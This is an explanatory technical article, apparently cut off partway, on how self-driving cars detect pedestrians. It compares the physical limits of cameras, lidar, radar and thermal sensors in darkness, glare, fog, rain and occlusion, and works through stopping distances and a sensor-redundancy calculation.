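# Pedestrian detection in self-driving cars: the limits of cameras and the case for lidar and radar

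## The task of detecting a pedestrian, and the sensors used for it

Pedestrian detection is the part of automated driving that finds people on foot near a car's path early enough for the car to slow down or steer around them. Cars that do this nearly always use cameras. Some also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. Lidar and radar add cost, and one argument against including them is that people drive without them, relying on their eyes, so a car with cameras on every side and good enough software should be able to as well.

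The argument has some force, because human driving shows that visible light carries enough information to avoid pedestrians nearly all of the time. But a camera and a computer may not extract as much from that light as an eye and a brain do, and the human record may not be good enough to copy.

That record is poor in the dark. Of the 7,080 pedestrian deaths in the US in 2024, 76% occurred in the dark, 20% in daylight and the rest at dawn or dusk, according to *Pedestrians* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. This is the newest breakdown by light condition. For 2025, NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates 6,529 pedestrian deaths, 8% fewer than in 2024. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) projected 6,732 for the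 same year from the counts of state safety offices. State counts usually run a little higher than federal ones, partly because some states include deaths more than 30 days after the crash and crashes on private property such as parking lots.

Poor night vision does not explain all of those deaths, since "dark" includes streets with working lamps. In an estimated 15% of the fatal crashes, a driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more, and in 27% a pedestrian who died did, so replacing the driver with a camera-only system might prevent some of the deaths. The 76% also can't be converted into a risk per mile walked at night because, as Jackson and colleagues note, there are no good national data on how far people walk. Still, a system that replicated human sight would be weakest in the conditions where most pedestrians die.

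### From sensing to braking

A woman in a dark coat walks out from behind a parked van at night, some way ahead of a moving car. Several things have to go right before the car brakes for her.

To detect a pedestrian, a car needs light from the headlights or another source to reflect off the person into a camera, or a laser pulse (lidar) or radio wave (radar) to return from the person's body. Little or no signal reaches the sensors from a pedestrian behind a parked van. This is an example of occlusion, in which another object hides all or part of a person. Glare, fog or dust can have a similar effect on someone in plain view. If the sensors record no trace of a person, the software cannot detect them, but it can still slow the car beside a row of parked vans in case someone is there.

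A pedestrian may appear in the sensor data as a patch of slightly darker pixels or a small cluster of distance points. The detector, the software that finds and labels objects, is usually a neural network. It has to pick that patch or cluster out from the background (detection) and assign it to a category such as pedestrian, cyclist or post (classification). Many detectors do both in one pass, but the two steps can fail separately. For example, a system may register something solid in the road but label it wrongly. Sensors can also contribute unequally to the two steps. Waymo (2020) reported that an earlier generation of its robotaxi used perimeter lidars to detect obstacles close to the car and perimeter cameras to supply the extra detail needed to identify them.

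A single detection gives little more than a pedestrian's position. Tracking links detections from successive moments into one moving object, which lets the system estimate her speed and direction. A track can break when another car passes in front of her, or when her label flips between "pedestrian" and something else and the software starts again with no history of her movement. Prediction then extends the track a few seconds ahead to estimate whether she will stop at the edge of the lane or keep walking. A system built on the assumption that people cross at junctions will often be wrong, since 73% of American pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened away from intersections, by NHTSA's count. The planning software chooses whether to brake and how hard only after these steps, and the brakes then need a moment to build up force.

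Some newer systems train a single network to do several of these steps, so the steps may not be separate in the code. The system still has to do each one, and it can miss the woman at any of them.

The case for more or different sensors depends mostly on whether the system failed to sense the pedestrian or sensed her and misjudged the data. Such sensors directly address a failure to sense. If the camera image clearly showed her outline and the detector ignored it, better training might have been enough. The distinction is imperfect, because a second sensor can also make the judgment easier. A measured distance, for example, leaves less to infer from a dim image. The two failures also tend to look the same from outside the system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reviewed crashes of Teslas running Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates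 and brakes using cameras alone. In one group of crashes, the agency found that the system "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". This finding concerns vehicles, not pedestrians, but it covers both kinds of failure, since a car that never detected the vehicle ahead may have lacked the data, while one that lost track of it had the data at least for a while.

### The time available

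All of these steps take time, during which the car keeps moving. The distance it needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay between the moment the person could first be sensed and the moment the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration. The table uses 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Speed | Delay | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
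|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 0.5 s | 6 m | 9 m | 15 m |
| 25 mph | 1.5 s | 17 m | 9 m | 26 m |
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 0.5 s | 9 m | 23 m | 32 m |
| 40 mph | 1.5 s | 27 m | 23 m | 50 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 0.5 s | 15 m | 60 m | 75 m |
| 65 mph | 1.5 s | 44 m | 60 m | 104 m |

At 40 mph, a car travels another 18 m for each second that braking is delayed. The distance is the same whether the delay comes from a slow computer, a detector that takes ten more frames to register a pedestrian in a dark coat, or a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would wait at the kerb.

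A pedestrian who comes into view 3 m to the side of a car's path and walks toward it at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary pace, reaches the path in about 2.1 seconds. A car at 40 mph covers 38 m in that time, so if it is 38 m away when she appears, it will hit her unless it brakes. If braking is delayed by 0.5 s, the car stops about 6 m short of her. If it is delayed by 1.5 s, the car hits her at roughly 28 mph. A car at 25 mph covers 24 m in the same 2.1 seconds, and if it starts from that distance, a 1.5 s delay leads to an impact at about 11 mph.

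Sensor range matters more as speed rises, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 65 mph, a system has to detect a person 75 m away even if every later step is quick. Jackson and colleagues report that over five years, 56.7% of crashes involving pedestrians who were crossing expressways were fatal. At city speeds the distances are short, and often the harder problem is that the person comes into view late, for example from behind a parked van, which longer range doesn't solve.

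A wet road lengthens the braking distance. If the deceleration drops to 4 m/s², it increases from 23 m to 40 m at 40 mph.

### Misses and false alarms

A detector gives each candidate object a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the designers choose a threshold above which the system treats the object as a pedestrian. A miss, or false negative, is a pedestrian the system does not detect. A false alarm, or false positive, is a detection where there is no pedestrian, perhaps of a figure on a poster or the shadow of a post.

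Lowering the detector's threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In a hypothetical example, 100 pedestrians appear along a route. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds 90 of them and raises 2 false alarms. At 0.3, it finds 96 and raises 15 false alarms. The miss rate falls from 10% to 4%, but the car may brake unnecessarily 15 times instead of 2.

False alarms are a problem partly because hard braking on a fast road risks a collision from behind, and because drivers switch off a feature that keeps startling them, but the main problem is how many there can be. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, and nearly all of them contain no pedestrian in danger. Even one false alarm per 10,000 frames would mean three or four an hour. Designers therefore tend to require that a detection persist over several frames before the car acts on it. This removes many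 false alarms but delays the response. Three frames at ten a second take 0.3 s, in which a car at 40 mph travels about 5 m.

Failing to detect a pedestrian in a single frame is usually harmless, since the next frame comes a tenth of a second later. Misses are dangerous when they continue from frame to frame, which is most likely when their cause persists. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat on an unlit road is about as hard to detect in one frame as in the next.

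The miss rate alone is a poor measure of a detector, since anyone can lower it by moving the threshold. A better sensor or network should produce fewer misses at the same rate of false alarms, and a fair comparison between sensor sets has to hold either the miss rate or the false alarm rate fixed.

### Cameras, lidar and radar

A camera records a scene in fine detail and color, which lets a system read a traffic light or tell a person from a signpost. A single image contains no direct measurement of distance, so the software has to infer it. At night, the camera depends on light from headlights and street lamps.

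Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, each at a measured distance. It supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. However, the points are much sparser than a camera's pixels and carry no color.

Radar sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure an object's distance and its radial speed, meaning how fast it approaches or recedes. It works in the dark and works better in fog and rain than cameras or lidar, but it shows an object's shape only coarsely.

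Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what is around the car. The U.S. Department of Transportation recommends it in *Select the Right Combination of Sensors to Match Application Needs* (2026), on the grounds that no single technology offers geometric accuracy, scene understanding, robustness to weather and cheap close-range detection all at once. The document summarizes a review of sensor characteristics. It gives a reason to expect fusion to help detect pedestrians, but it does not measure how many fewer pedestrians a car would miss.

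### What current vehicles carry, and who is responsible for a miss

The consequences of failing to detect a pedestrian depend on whether a human is there to correct the error. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. At Level 4, a driverless system drives within set areas and conditions without a human ready to take over. Ordinary cars may also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes by itself when it predicts an imminent collision and otherwise leaves the driving to the driver.

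Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses cameras, lidar and radar in its driverless cars. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars for its sixth-generation design, with overlapping fields of view that reach up to 500 m. Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation with that design and described lidar and radar as the backup when a camera's view is limited. The new cameras have 17 megapixels each. According to The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break*, the Ojai now carries riders with this sensor set and replaces the Jaguar I-PACE, which has 29 cameras.

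Tesla relies on cameras for its self-driving features. In the Model Y, these are on the front, rear, left and right of the car, according to *About Self-Driving* in the owner's manual. Earlier Teslas also used radar, and NHTSA dates the move to cameras alone from mid-2021. The agency estimates that about 2.4 million vehicles have Full Self-Driving (FSD). In the cars Tesla sells to the public, FSD is a driver-assistance system. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* states that it requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

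However, camera-only systems no longer always have a human driver to back them up. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) classes the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi that typically has no steering wheel or pedals, as a Level 4 vehicle. By September, customers could book driverless rides in it, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). *Seeing Like a Sedan*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, reports that the Cybercab has eight cameras and no lidar or radar.

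In a supervised car, the driver can brake if the car fails to, but first has to notice that it isn't braking. At 40 mph, the car travels 18 m for each second that takes, as calculated above. Tesla's *About Autopilot*, in an earlier edition of the Model Y manual, lists poorly lit roads at night, heavy rain, direct sunlight and oncoming headlights among the conditions in which the car's driver-assistance features may not work as intended. A Cybercab has no driver to act on such a warning, so its cameras and software have to cope with those conditions or recognize them in time to slow down or stop.

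## What the physics of cameras, lidar and radar allows

How well a Cybercab's cameras detect a pedestrian at night or when facing a low sun depends first on how much light reaches them from the pedestrian and how much of the contrast between the pedestrian and the background they record. Lidar and radar detect echoes of their own signals, so they miss pedestrians in partly different conditions.

### Cameras in the dark and in glare

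Each pixel in a camera collects light for a set exposure time and turns the photons into electrons. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. Engineers call this variation shot noise. At 10,000 electrons it is about 100, or 1%. At 20 electrons it is about 4.5, or 22%. The electronics add a few electrons of noise, which matters only in the dark.

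Suppose the woman in the dark coat is 50 m ahead on an unlit road. Each pixel on her coat collects 20 electrons, and each pixel on the road behind her collects 15. The difference of 5 is about the size of the noise in a single pixel, but she covers many pixels. If the camera's focal length equals 2,000 pixel widths, an object of height H at distance Z appears 2,000·H/Z pixels tall. If she is 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide, she covers about 68 by 20 pixels, or 1,360 in all, and averaging over them reduces the random error by a factor of about 37. A detector that combines the pixels well could therefore find her even in a very noisy image. Real scenes are harder because bushes and shadows also differ from the road by a few electrons.

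At 100 m, the headlights deliver a quarter as much light to each square metre of a pedestrian's coat as at 50 m, and the coat covers a quarter as many pixels. A longer exposure collects more light, but it also blurs anything that moves. A pedestrian crossing 20 m ahead at 1.4 m/s moves across the image at 140 pixels per second, so a 30 ms exposure smears her over about 4 pixels. Raising the camera's gain brightens the image without adding light, and it amplifies the noise along with the signal.

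Glare causes the opposite problem, saturation. A pixel can hold only so many electrons, and once it is full, its reading stays at the maximum however much more light arrives. If a low sun or an oncoming headlight saturates the pixels in the part of the image where a pedestrian appears, they all have the same value and her outline disappears. A shorter exposure avoids this but captures very little light from the dark parts of the scene. High-dynamic-range cameras combine short and long exposures, which helps when a scene contains both a headlight and an unlit pavement.

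Some of the bright light also scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen and lands on pixels that record other parts of the scene. If it adds 1,000 electrons to every pixel around the woman in the example, her coat still differs from the road by 5 electrons, but the shot noise rises from about 4.5 electrons to 32. Software can subtract the average glare, but the extra noise remains. A camera can therefore miss a pedestrian who appears near the sun, even without saturating.

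### How software gets distance from images

The software can infer how far away a pedestrian is by using her apparent size, a second camera, or changes in the image as the car moves.

The first method rearranges the size formula to give distance, Z = f·H/h, where f is the focal length in pixels, H is the person's real height and h is their height in the image. The software does not know H, but adults vary little in height. *MonoLoco* (Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi, 2019) uses data on 63,000 European adults, with average heights of 178 cm for men and 165 cm for women and a spread of about 7 cm within each group. For a pedestrian 20 m away, *Perceiving Humans* (2020) puts the error from height differences alone at about 1 m. The error grows in proportion to distance, so it would be about 2.5 m at 50 m and 5 m at 100 m.

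Distance is harder to estimate for children. A child 1.2 m tall at 20 m appears as tall as an average adult at about 28.5 m, so software that assumed adult height would place the child too far away. A network can correct for this if it recognizes a child's proportions. It can also estimate distance from the point where the feet meet the road, but this requires the road's slope and the camera's tilt. For a camera 1.4 m above a flat road, an uncorrected tilt of 0.1° shifts the estimate at 50 m by about 3 m.

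In practice, a single camera can estimate a pedestrian's distance fairly well. Bertoni and colleagues trained a small network to do this from the positions of a person's joints in one image, and tested it on KITTI, a set of recorded street scenes. Its average error ranged from 0.86 m for the easiest pedestrians to 1.17 m for the hardest, who were small in the image or partly hidden. A two-camera method had an error of 0.63 m on the easiest and 1.94 m on the hardest. Huang (2026), in *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving*, gives a much larger typical error for single cameras, 15–30%, which rises beyond 50 m. But Huang studies vehicles and road debris, whose real size is harder to guess than an adult's.

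With two cameras a distance B apart, a pedestrian appears at slightly different positions in the two images. This shift, the disparity d, gives the distance without any assumption about her height:

Z = fB/d

A small error δd in the disparity changes Z by fB·δd/d². Substituting d = fB/Z gives

δZ = Z²·δd/(fB)

The error therefore grows with the square of the distance. Huang describes a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a spacing of 30 cm as typical for a truck. With those values and a disparity error of half a pixel, the distance error is about 2 m at 50 m and 8 m at 100 m.

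Half a pixel is a cautious assumption. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) reports an error of about 0.1 pixel for stereo cameras that rely on ambient light, which would reduce the distance errors to 0.4 m and 1.7 m. That accuracy is harder to achieve in a moving car, because a twist of just 0.01° between the two cameras shifts the disparity by 0.35 pixels. Mounting the cameras farther apart reduces the distance error, but the width of a vehicle limits the spacing to about 2 m, according to *Depth Sensing Beyond LiDAR Range* (2020). At that spacing, a half-pixel error produces a distance error of about 1.3 m at 100 m. The benefit is smaller for people off to the side because, as *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) notes, the effective spacing between the cameras is shorter at an angle.

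The error from apparent size grows only in proportion to distance, so it eventually becomes smaller than the stereo error. In the truck example, the stereo error passes 5% of the distance at 60 m. *MonStereo* (2020) puts the crossover for people at just over 20 m, assuming a full pixel of disparity error. A second camera therefore helps most with people who are fairly close.

The third cue is the car's motion. As a car approaches a pedestrian at 40 mph, her image grows from 68 pixels tall at 50 m to about 70.5 pixels a tenth of a second later. The software can divide the image's height by its growth rate to get the time to collision, about 2.8 s, without knowing her height or distance. Multiplying that time by the car's speed gives the distance. An error of half a pixel in the measured growth would change the result by about 20%, so the software has to combine many frames, which takes time.

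Errors of this size will rarely affect whether a car can stop in time. At 40 mph, a car travels 2 m in about 0.1 s, which is much less than the delay when a detector needs ten extra frames to register a person in a dark coat. The case for adding lidar or radar to avoid hitting pedestrians therefore depends more on whether a camera detects a person at all than on how precisely it locates them.

### Lidar: counting points on a person

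Lidar converts the delay Δt of each echo into a distance, R = c·Δt/2, where c is the speed of light. An echo from 50 m takes about 333 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts the distance by 15 cm. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (Li, Duthon and colleagues, 2020) lists an accuracy of 5 cm for the Velodyne Ultra Puck, a lidar that many test vehicles carried. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) lists 2 cm or better for Velodyne's larger HDL-64. Lidar's error does not grow with the square of the distance, as it does with stereo cameras.

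Darkness hardly affects lidar, but sunlight can shorten its range slightly. Sunlight contains the same near-infrared wavelengths as the laser and adds background noise, and the receiver can detect an echo only if it rises above that noise. A low sun shining straight into the receiver can hide weak echoes from that direction, but not from the rest of the scene.

The laser samples the scene at fixed angles. For small angles, the number of points on a person of width W and height H at distance Z is

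N = W·H/(Z²·α·β)

where α and β are the horizontal and vertical spacing in radians. The table gives the count for one scan of a person 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall.

| Spacing, horizontal by vertical | 50 m | 75 m | 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1° by 0.2° | 56 | 25 | 14 |
| 0.2° by 0.33° | 17 | 8 | 4 |

The second row corresponds to the Ultra Puck at ten scans a second, the setting Li and colleagues used. The HDL-64's vertical spacing is also 0.33° at best, so the first row describes a finer sensor than either of these.

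Fourteen lidar points at 100 m form about five rows of three, which could come from a person, a post or a bush. They still show that something solid is there and how far away it is, and a new scan adds more points every tenth of a second. If a parked car hides everything below a pedestrian's shoulders, leaving a visible patch 0.5 m by 0.4 m, the finer lidar gets about 13 points from it at 50 m and 3 at 100 m. The camera in the earlier example gets 320 pixels of the same patch at 50 m.

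Those counts hold only if every pulse produces an echo strong enough to register, which depends on the pedestrian's clothing. In clear air, an echo's strength is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. Bijelic and colleagues list a range of 50 m for a surface that reflects 10% of the light and 120 m for one that reflects 80%. The lidar therefore stops registering dark clothing at a shorter distance than pale clothing.

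Reflectivity can vary widely across one person. The upper half of the dummy that Li and colleagues used returned much more light than the lower half, which was about as dark as a test board with 5% reflectivity. The Ultra Puck lidar has a rated range of 200 m at 80% reflectivity. Scaling by the square root of the reflectivity gives a range of about 50 m for the dummy's lower half. That is roughly the distance a car at 40 mph needs to stop if braking starts after 1.5 s, but well short of the 75 m needed at 65 mph even with a quick response. Newer lidars reach farther, although eye-safety rules limit how much makers can raise the laser power. A black coat may also return more lidar light than its color suggests, since some dyes that absorb visible light reflect near-infrared.

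Reflective strips, by contrast, strengthen the echo because they send light back toward its source, as traffic signs do. Signs gave by far the strongest echoes in Li and colleagues' tests. The distance at which a lidar detects a pedestrian in a high-visibility vest is therefore a poor guide to how far away it will detect one in ordinary dark clothes.

### Radar: speed, weak echoes and coarse angles

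Car radars transmit radio waves at 76–81 GHz, with a wavelength, λ, of just under 4 mm. Antennas for this band are small enough to fit behind a bumper (*Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array*, 2025). Like lidar, radar measures distance from the delay of an echo. Most current units can separate objects whose distances from the radar differ by 4–10 cm (*3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars*, 2025).

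Radar also measures speed in a single observation. An object approaching at radial speed v raises the echo's frequency by 2v/λ, the Doppler shift, where λ is the radar's wavelength. A person walking straight toward a stationary radar at 1.4 m/s raises the frequency by about 720 Hz. Arms and legs move at different speeds from the torso, and *Doppler-Resilient 802.11ad-Based Ultra-Short Range Automotive Joint Radar-Communications System* (2019) shows these movements as separate traces in measurements of a walking adult. This pattern can help software tell a pedestrian from a post.

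However, the Doppler shift depends only on motion toward or away from the radar, and someone crossing at right angles in front of it has almost none. The pedestrian in the earlier stopping example starts 3 m to the side of the path and 38 m ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph. Her walking adds about 0.11 m/s to the speed at which the gap closes, compared with 1.4 m/s if she walked toward the car. A radar that observes for 20 ms can only just separate speeds 0.1 m/s apart, so her echo looks much like that of a parked car or a lamp post. Radar software often discounts stationary objects so that the car does not brake for manhole covers and overhead signs, and it may discount her too. A camera easily registers her sideways movement, which at 50 m would shift her image by nearly 6 pixels in a tenth of a second.

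A second difficulty is that pedestrians return a weak radar echo. Engineers describe an object's echo by its radar cross-section, the silhouette area of a large metal sphere that would return the same signal. For a small car seen from behind at more than 40 m, the international standard for test targets sets a band from 10 to 1,000 m², centred on 100 m². *Passenger Vehicle Surrogate Test Target Radar Return Repeatability* (Zeits, Nagy and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of real vehicles made for NHTSA. From behind, the five passenger vehicles stayed almost entirely within the band. Estimates for an adult at these frequencies are mostly between 0.1 and 1 m², which is 100 to 1,000 times less than the standard's central value for a car.

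The power of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, because the wave spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. A radar that could just detect a car at 250 m would therefore detect a person, who reflects much less, at roughly 45–80 m. A strong echo from a parked car can also mask the weaker echo from someone standing beside it.

The echo is also unsteady. A body reflects from many points at once, and Deep, Held and colleagues (2019), in *Polarimetric Radar Cross-Sections of Pedestrians at Automotive Radar Frequencies*, closely reproduced measured 77 GHz signatures by modelling it as a set of such points. Because the wavelength is only 4 mm, a small change of posture can make reflections that reinforced each other cancel instead. Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, measured an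 adult mannequin for NHTSA in ten sessions, taking it apart and reassembling it between sessions. When the mannequin faced one of the two radars, the share of readings within a sample band from the test-target standard ranged from 7% to 100% across sessions. In one of the two side-on positions, every reading from the same radar was within the band in all ten sessions. These figures are for a single sensor height, and averaging over three heights reduced the variation but did not remove it.

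Radar is also poor at measuring direction. The smallest angle that an antenna can resolve is roughly λ/D in radians, where λ is the wavelength and D is the antenna's width, or aperture. At 77 GHz, an aperture of 10 cm gives about 0.039 radians, or 2.2°, which spans about 2 m at a distance of 50 m. At that distance, the reflections from a parked car and a person standing within 2 m to its side can merge, unless a difference in distance or Doppler shift separates them. *HOMER* (2026) derives the same rule for a row of antennas spaced half a wavelength apart, and gives 1.3° for a row of 86. That row is about 17 cm long and would resolve about 1.2 m at 50 m.

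The next table sets the example sensors side by side for a person at 50 m.

| | Camera (focal length 2,000 pixels) | Lidar (0.1° by 0.2°) | Radar (10 cm aperture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways detail | 2.5 cm | 9 cm | 2 m |
| Samples on the person | 1,360 pixels | 56 points | One or a few echoes |
| Distance | About 2 m error with stereo | 2–5 cm error | 4–10 cm resolution |
| Speed | From successive frames | From successive scans | Radial speed in one observation |

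Some lidars also measure radial speed, using a continuous beam instead of pulses. In 2020, Li and colleagues described them as much more expensive and not yet common in cars.

### What imaging radar adds

Older car radars measure distance, horizontal angle and radial speed, but measure height poorly. Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, adds the vertical angle. This lets software tell that an overhead sign is above the road and a manhole cover is in it, so it has less reason to discard stationary echoes and is less likely to miss a person standing still or crossing the road.

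The improvement comes from more antennas. A radar with several transmitters and receivers treats each transmitter-receiver pair as one antenna at a combined position, creating a "virtual" array larger than the physical one. *3D Point Splatting for mmWave Radar Novel View Synthesis* (2026) describes a unit with 12 transmitters and 16 receivers, which make 192 pairs. Many pairs share a position, leaving 134 distinct ones. Of these, 86 form the only complete horizontal row, and the other rows are too sparse to measure height usefully. A filled square array 10 cm on each side would need about 2,600 positions. *DeeperRadar* (2026) notes that more receiving channels add cost and complexity, so it uses fewer and takes the missing angular detail from a camera.

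In their review, *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 4D radar still produces sparser, less complete point clouds than lidar. It also still measures only speed toward or away from the sensor, so sideways movement has to come from tracking or another sensor. They also write that the radar's own processing usually discards echoes below a threshold before any neural network gets the data, so a pedestrian's faint echo can be lost. Passing on the rawer signal would preserve that echo, but it would require much more data and software that depends closely on one radar's design.

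### Fog and rain

Fog removes a constant fraction of light per metre, so the share that survives a path of length x is e^(−σx), where σ is the extinction coefficient. We can calculate σ from the reported visibility V, but the formula depends on how visibility is defined. The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* reports that Koschmieder proposed in 1924 to define it as the distance at which a black object's contrast against the sky falls to 2%, which gives σ = 3.9/V. The WMO itself uses 5%, which gives σ = 3.0/V.

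Suppose fog limits visibility to 100 m and a pedestrian is 50 m away. By Koschmieder's definition of visibility, the pedestrian's contrast in a daytime image falls to about 14% of its clear-air value. The lidar's echo falls to about 2%, because the laser pulse has to cross the fog twice. By the WMO's definition, the figures are 22% and 5%. Even at 5%, the echo is as weak as one from the same person at about 220 m in clear air. In daylight, fog therefore takes away proportionally more of a lidar's signal than of a camera's.

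At night the camera loses this advantage, because light from the headlights also has to travel to the pedestrian and back. Droplets near the car scatter some of that light straight into the lens, creating a bright haze across the whole image. Lidar can partly distinguish the pedestrian from the droplets because echoes from the nearer droplets return sooner.

Measurements support the calculation. Li and colleagues placed boards, a dummy, a car and traffic signs in a 30 m fog chamber, filled it until visibility was 10 m and recorded the lidar as the fog cleared. At 15 m, the lidar barely detected the board with 5% reflectivity and the dummy's lower half when visibility was 40 m, but detected both when it reached 80 m. In thick fog, the lidar at first reported distances that were too short because droplets reflected the pulse. According to the model the researchers fitted to the data, the lidar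 needs about 100 m of visibility to measure the darkest surfaces at 15–20 m and about 135 m to measure them at 25 m, though the 135 m figure has an average error of over 20 m. The formulas for reflectivity and extinction give a similar limit, a maximum range of about 18 m for such a surface in 100 m visibility.

Bijelic and colleagues tested four car lidars in the same facility. With visibility below 40 m, none could detect even a board with 90% reflectivity at 25 m. The fog also produced a cloud of false points around the sensors, and filtering these out removed some useful data. Raising the laser power extended the range in fog but risked overloading the receiver in clear air. Recording both the strongest and the last echo from each pulse recovered more of the real scene.

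Eye-safety rules allow lidar to use more power at a wavelength of 1,550 nm than at the usual 905 nm, but water absorbs more of the longer wavelength. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) reports that water absorbs over 100 times as much energy at 1,550 nm. It cites comparisons in which 905 nm lidar reached twice as far in rain of 25 mm an hour and 60% farther in fog.

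Radar is much less sensitive to fog because the droplets are tiny compared with its wavelength. The fog chamber's instruments could measure droplets of up to 0.04 mm, about a hundredth of radar's 4 mm wavelength. Most of the signal gets through 100 m of such fog. Rain weakens the echo more because raindrops are a few millimetres across, close to the wavelength. NHTSA's test teams measured radar cross-sections only in dry weather for that reason, and Wu and colleagues caution that radar is not immune to precipitation. A radar that cannot separate a pedestrian from a parked car on a clear day also cannot do so in fog, because its resolution is no better there.

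Rain also affects cameras and lidar by wetting the sensor and the person. Drops on a lens blur or block part of the image, and a thin film of water makes clothing reflect less light. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the 58 sequences of K-Radar, a set of recordings built around bad weather, by how much of the camera image remained usable. Snow, rain or fog hid the whole image in 9 sequences and part of it in 28. Because K-Radar focuses on bad weather, these shares are a poor guide to how often a driver would meet such conditions. Lidar and radar returns also thinned out in severe weather, often to a few points per object.

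Huang cites comparative tests in which the share of valid lidar measurements fell to 40% in heavy rain and 20% in fog, while 70% of stereo camera measurements stayed valid in both. A valid measurement doesn't guarantee that a pedestrian is detected, and the results depend on how dense the fog is. Still, the figures are consistent with the physics, and they are evidence against relying mainly on lidar in bad weather. Radar is a stronger candidate, but tests on recorded scenes are needed to show whether it improves detection enough to matter.

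### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that people and objects give off, typically at wavelengths of 8–14 micrometres. It needs no headlights, and visible glare hardly affects it. A face at 32°C emits about 35% more radiation in total than a road at 10°C, so an uncovered face stands out on a cool night even if the person wears black. The contrast shrinks when thick clothing insulates the body, rain cools the clothing, or the road is at 30°C. Thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than ordinary ones and don't measure distance directly. Ordinary glass blocks these wavelengths, so the camera has to be outside the windscreen. The longer wavelength helps in haze, but dense fog contains droplets at least as large as the wavelength, which scatter the radiation strongly.

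### Occlusion, and the sensors compared by condition

Radar can sometimes detect a person hidden behind a parked van, because radio waves bounce off the road under the van or off a nearby wall, reach the person and return. These bounces also produce echoes that appear to come from places where nobody is standing, so such an echo alone is not reliable evidence of a pedestrian.

When parked vehicles hide a pedestrian, a sensor's position can matter more than its type. A sensor in the front bumper is around 2 m ahead of a camera behind the windscreen, so at 40 mph it reaches the gap between two parked vans about 0.1 s earlier. Mounting a sensor higher helps little when the pedestrian is close behind a parked car. If the parked car is 1.5 m tall and 20 m ahead, and an adult 1.7 m tall stands a metre behind it, a roof sensor at 2 m can see the top 22 cm of the person and a camera at 1.4 m can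 see the top 20 cm. The car hides a child 1.2 m tall from both, except perhaps through its windows.

The table combines the measurements with the worked examples. "Little effect" means little loss of signal, but the detector may still miss the person.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Depends on lamps; noise can match the contrast of a dark coat | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
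| Glare | Saturation erases outlines; scattered light adds noise | Extra noise, mainly toward the sun | Little effect | Little effect from headlights |
| Fog, 100 m visibility, person at 50 m | 14–22% of contrast left by day | 2–5% of echo left | Most of the echo left | Some benefit in haze, little in dense fog |
| Rain | Drops hide part of the image; 70% valid stereo data in cited tests | 40% valid data in heavy rain in cited tests | Weaker echo | Wet clothing lowers contrast |
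| Distance, person at 100 m | 340 pixels; stereo error about 8 m | 14 points, possibly none from dark clothes | Resolves about 4 m sideways; faint echo | Usually fewer pixels than a camera |
| Occlusion | No image of hidden parts | No points from hidden parts | Occasional indirect echo | No image of hidden parts |

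## Whether a second kind of sensor makes missed pedestrians rarer

Glare can hide a pedestrian from a camera while barely affecting lidar, and a black coat can weaken the lidar echo from a pedestrian who is clearly visible to a camera on a bright day. If the two sensors tend to fail on different people, a car with both should miss fewer pedestrians than a car with one. The reduction depends on how often both sensors fail on the same person and on what the car does when only one detects someone.

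### The redundancy calculation

Suppose a camera with its detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and a lidar with its own detector does too. If the misses are independent, meaning that a camera miss makes a lidar miss no more likely, the chance that both miss the same person is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or 1 in 1,000,000. The second sensor has made misses a thousand times rarer.

Now suppose that both sensors miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 for a shared reason, such as a van that hides the pedestrian until the last moment. Each sensor still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, so each misses another 9 in 10,000 independently of the other. The joint rate, at which both miss the same pedestrian, is about 0.0001 + 0.0009² = 0.000101, or just over 1 in 10,000. That is about a tenth of the rate for one sensor alone, but 100 times what it would be if all misses were independent, even though the shared cause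 accounts for only a tenth of each sensor's misses. Improving the sensors separately would now help little, since halving each one's independent misses would reduce the joint rate by less than 1%.

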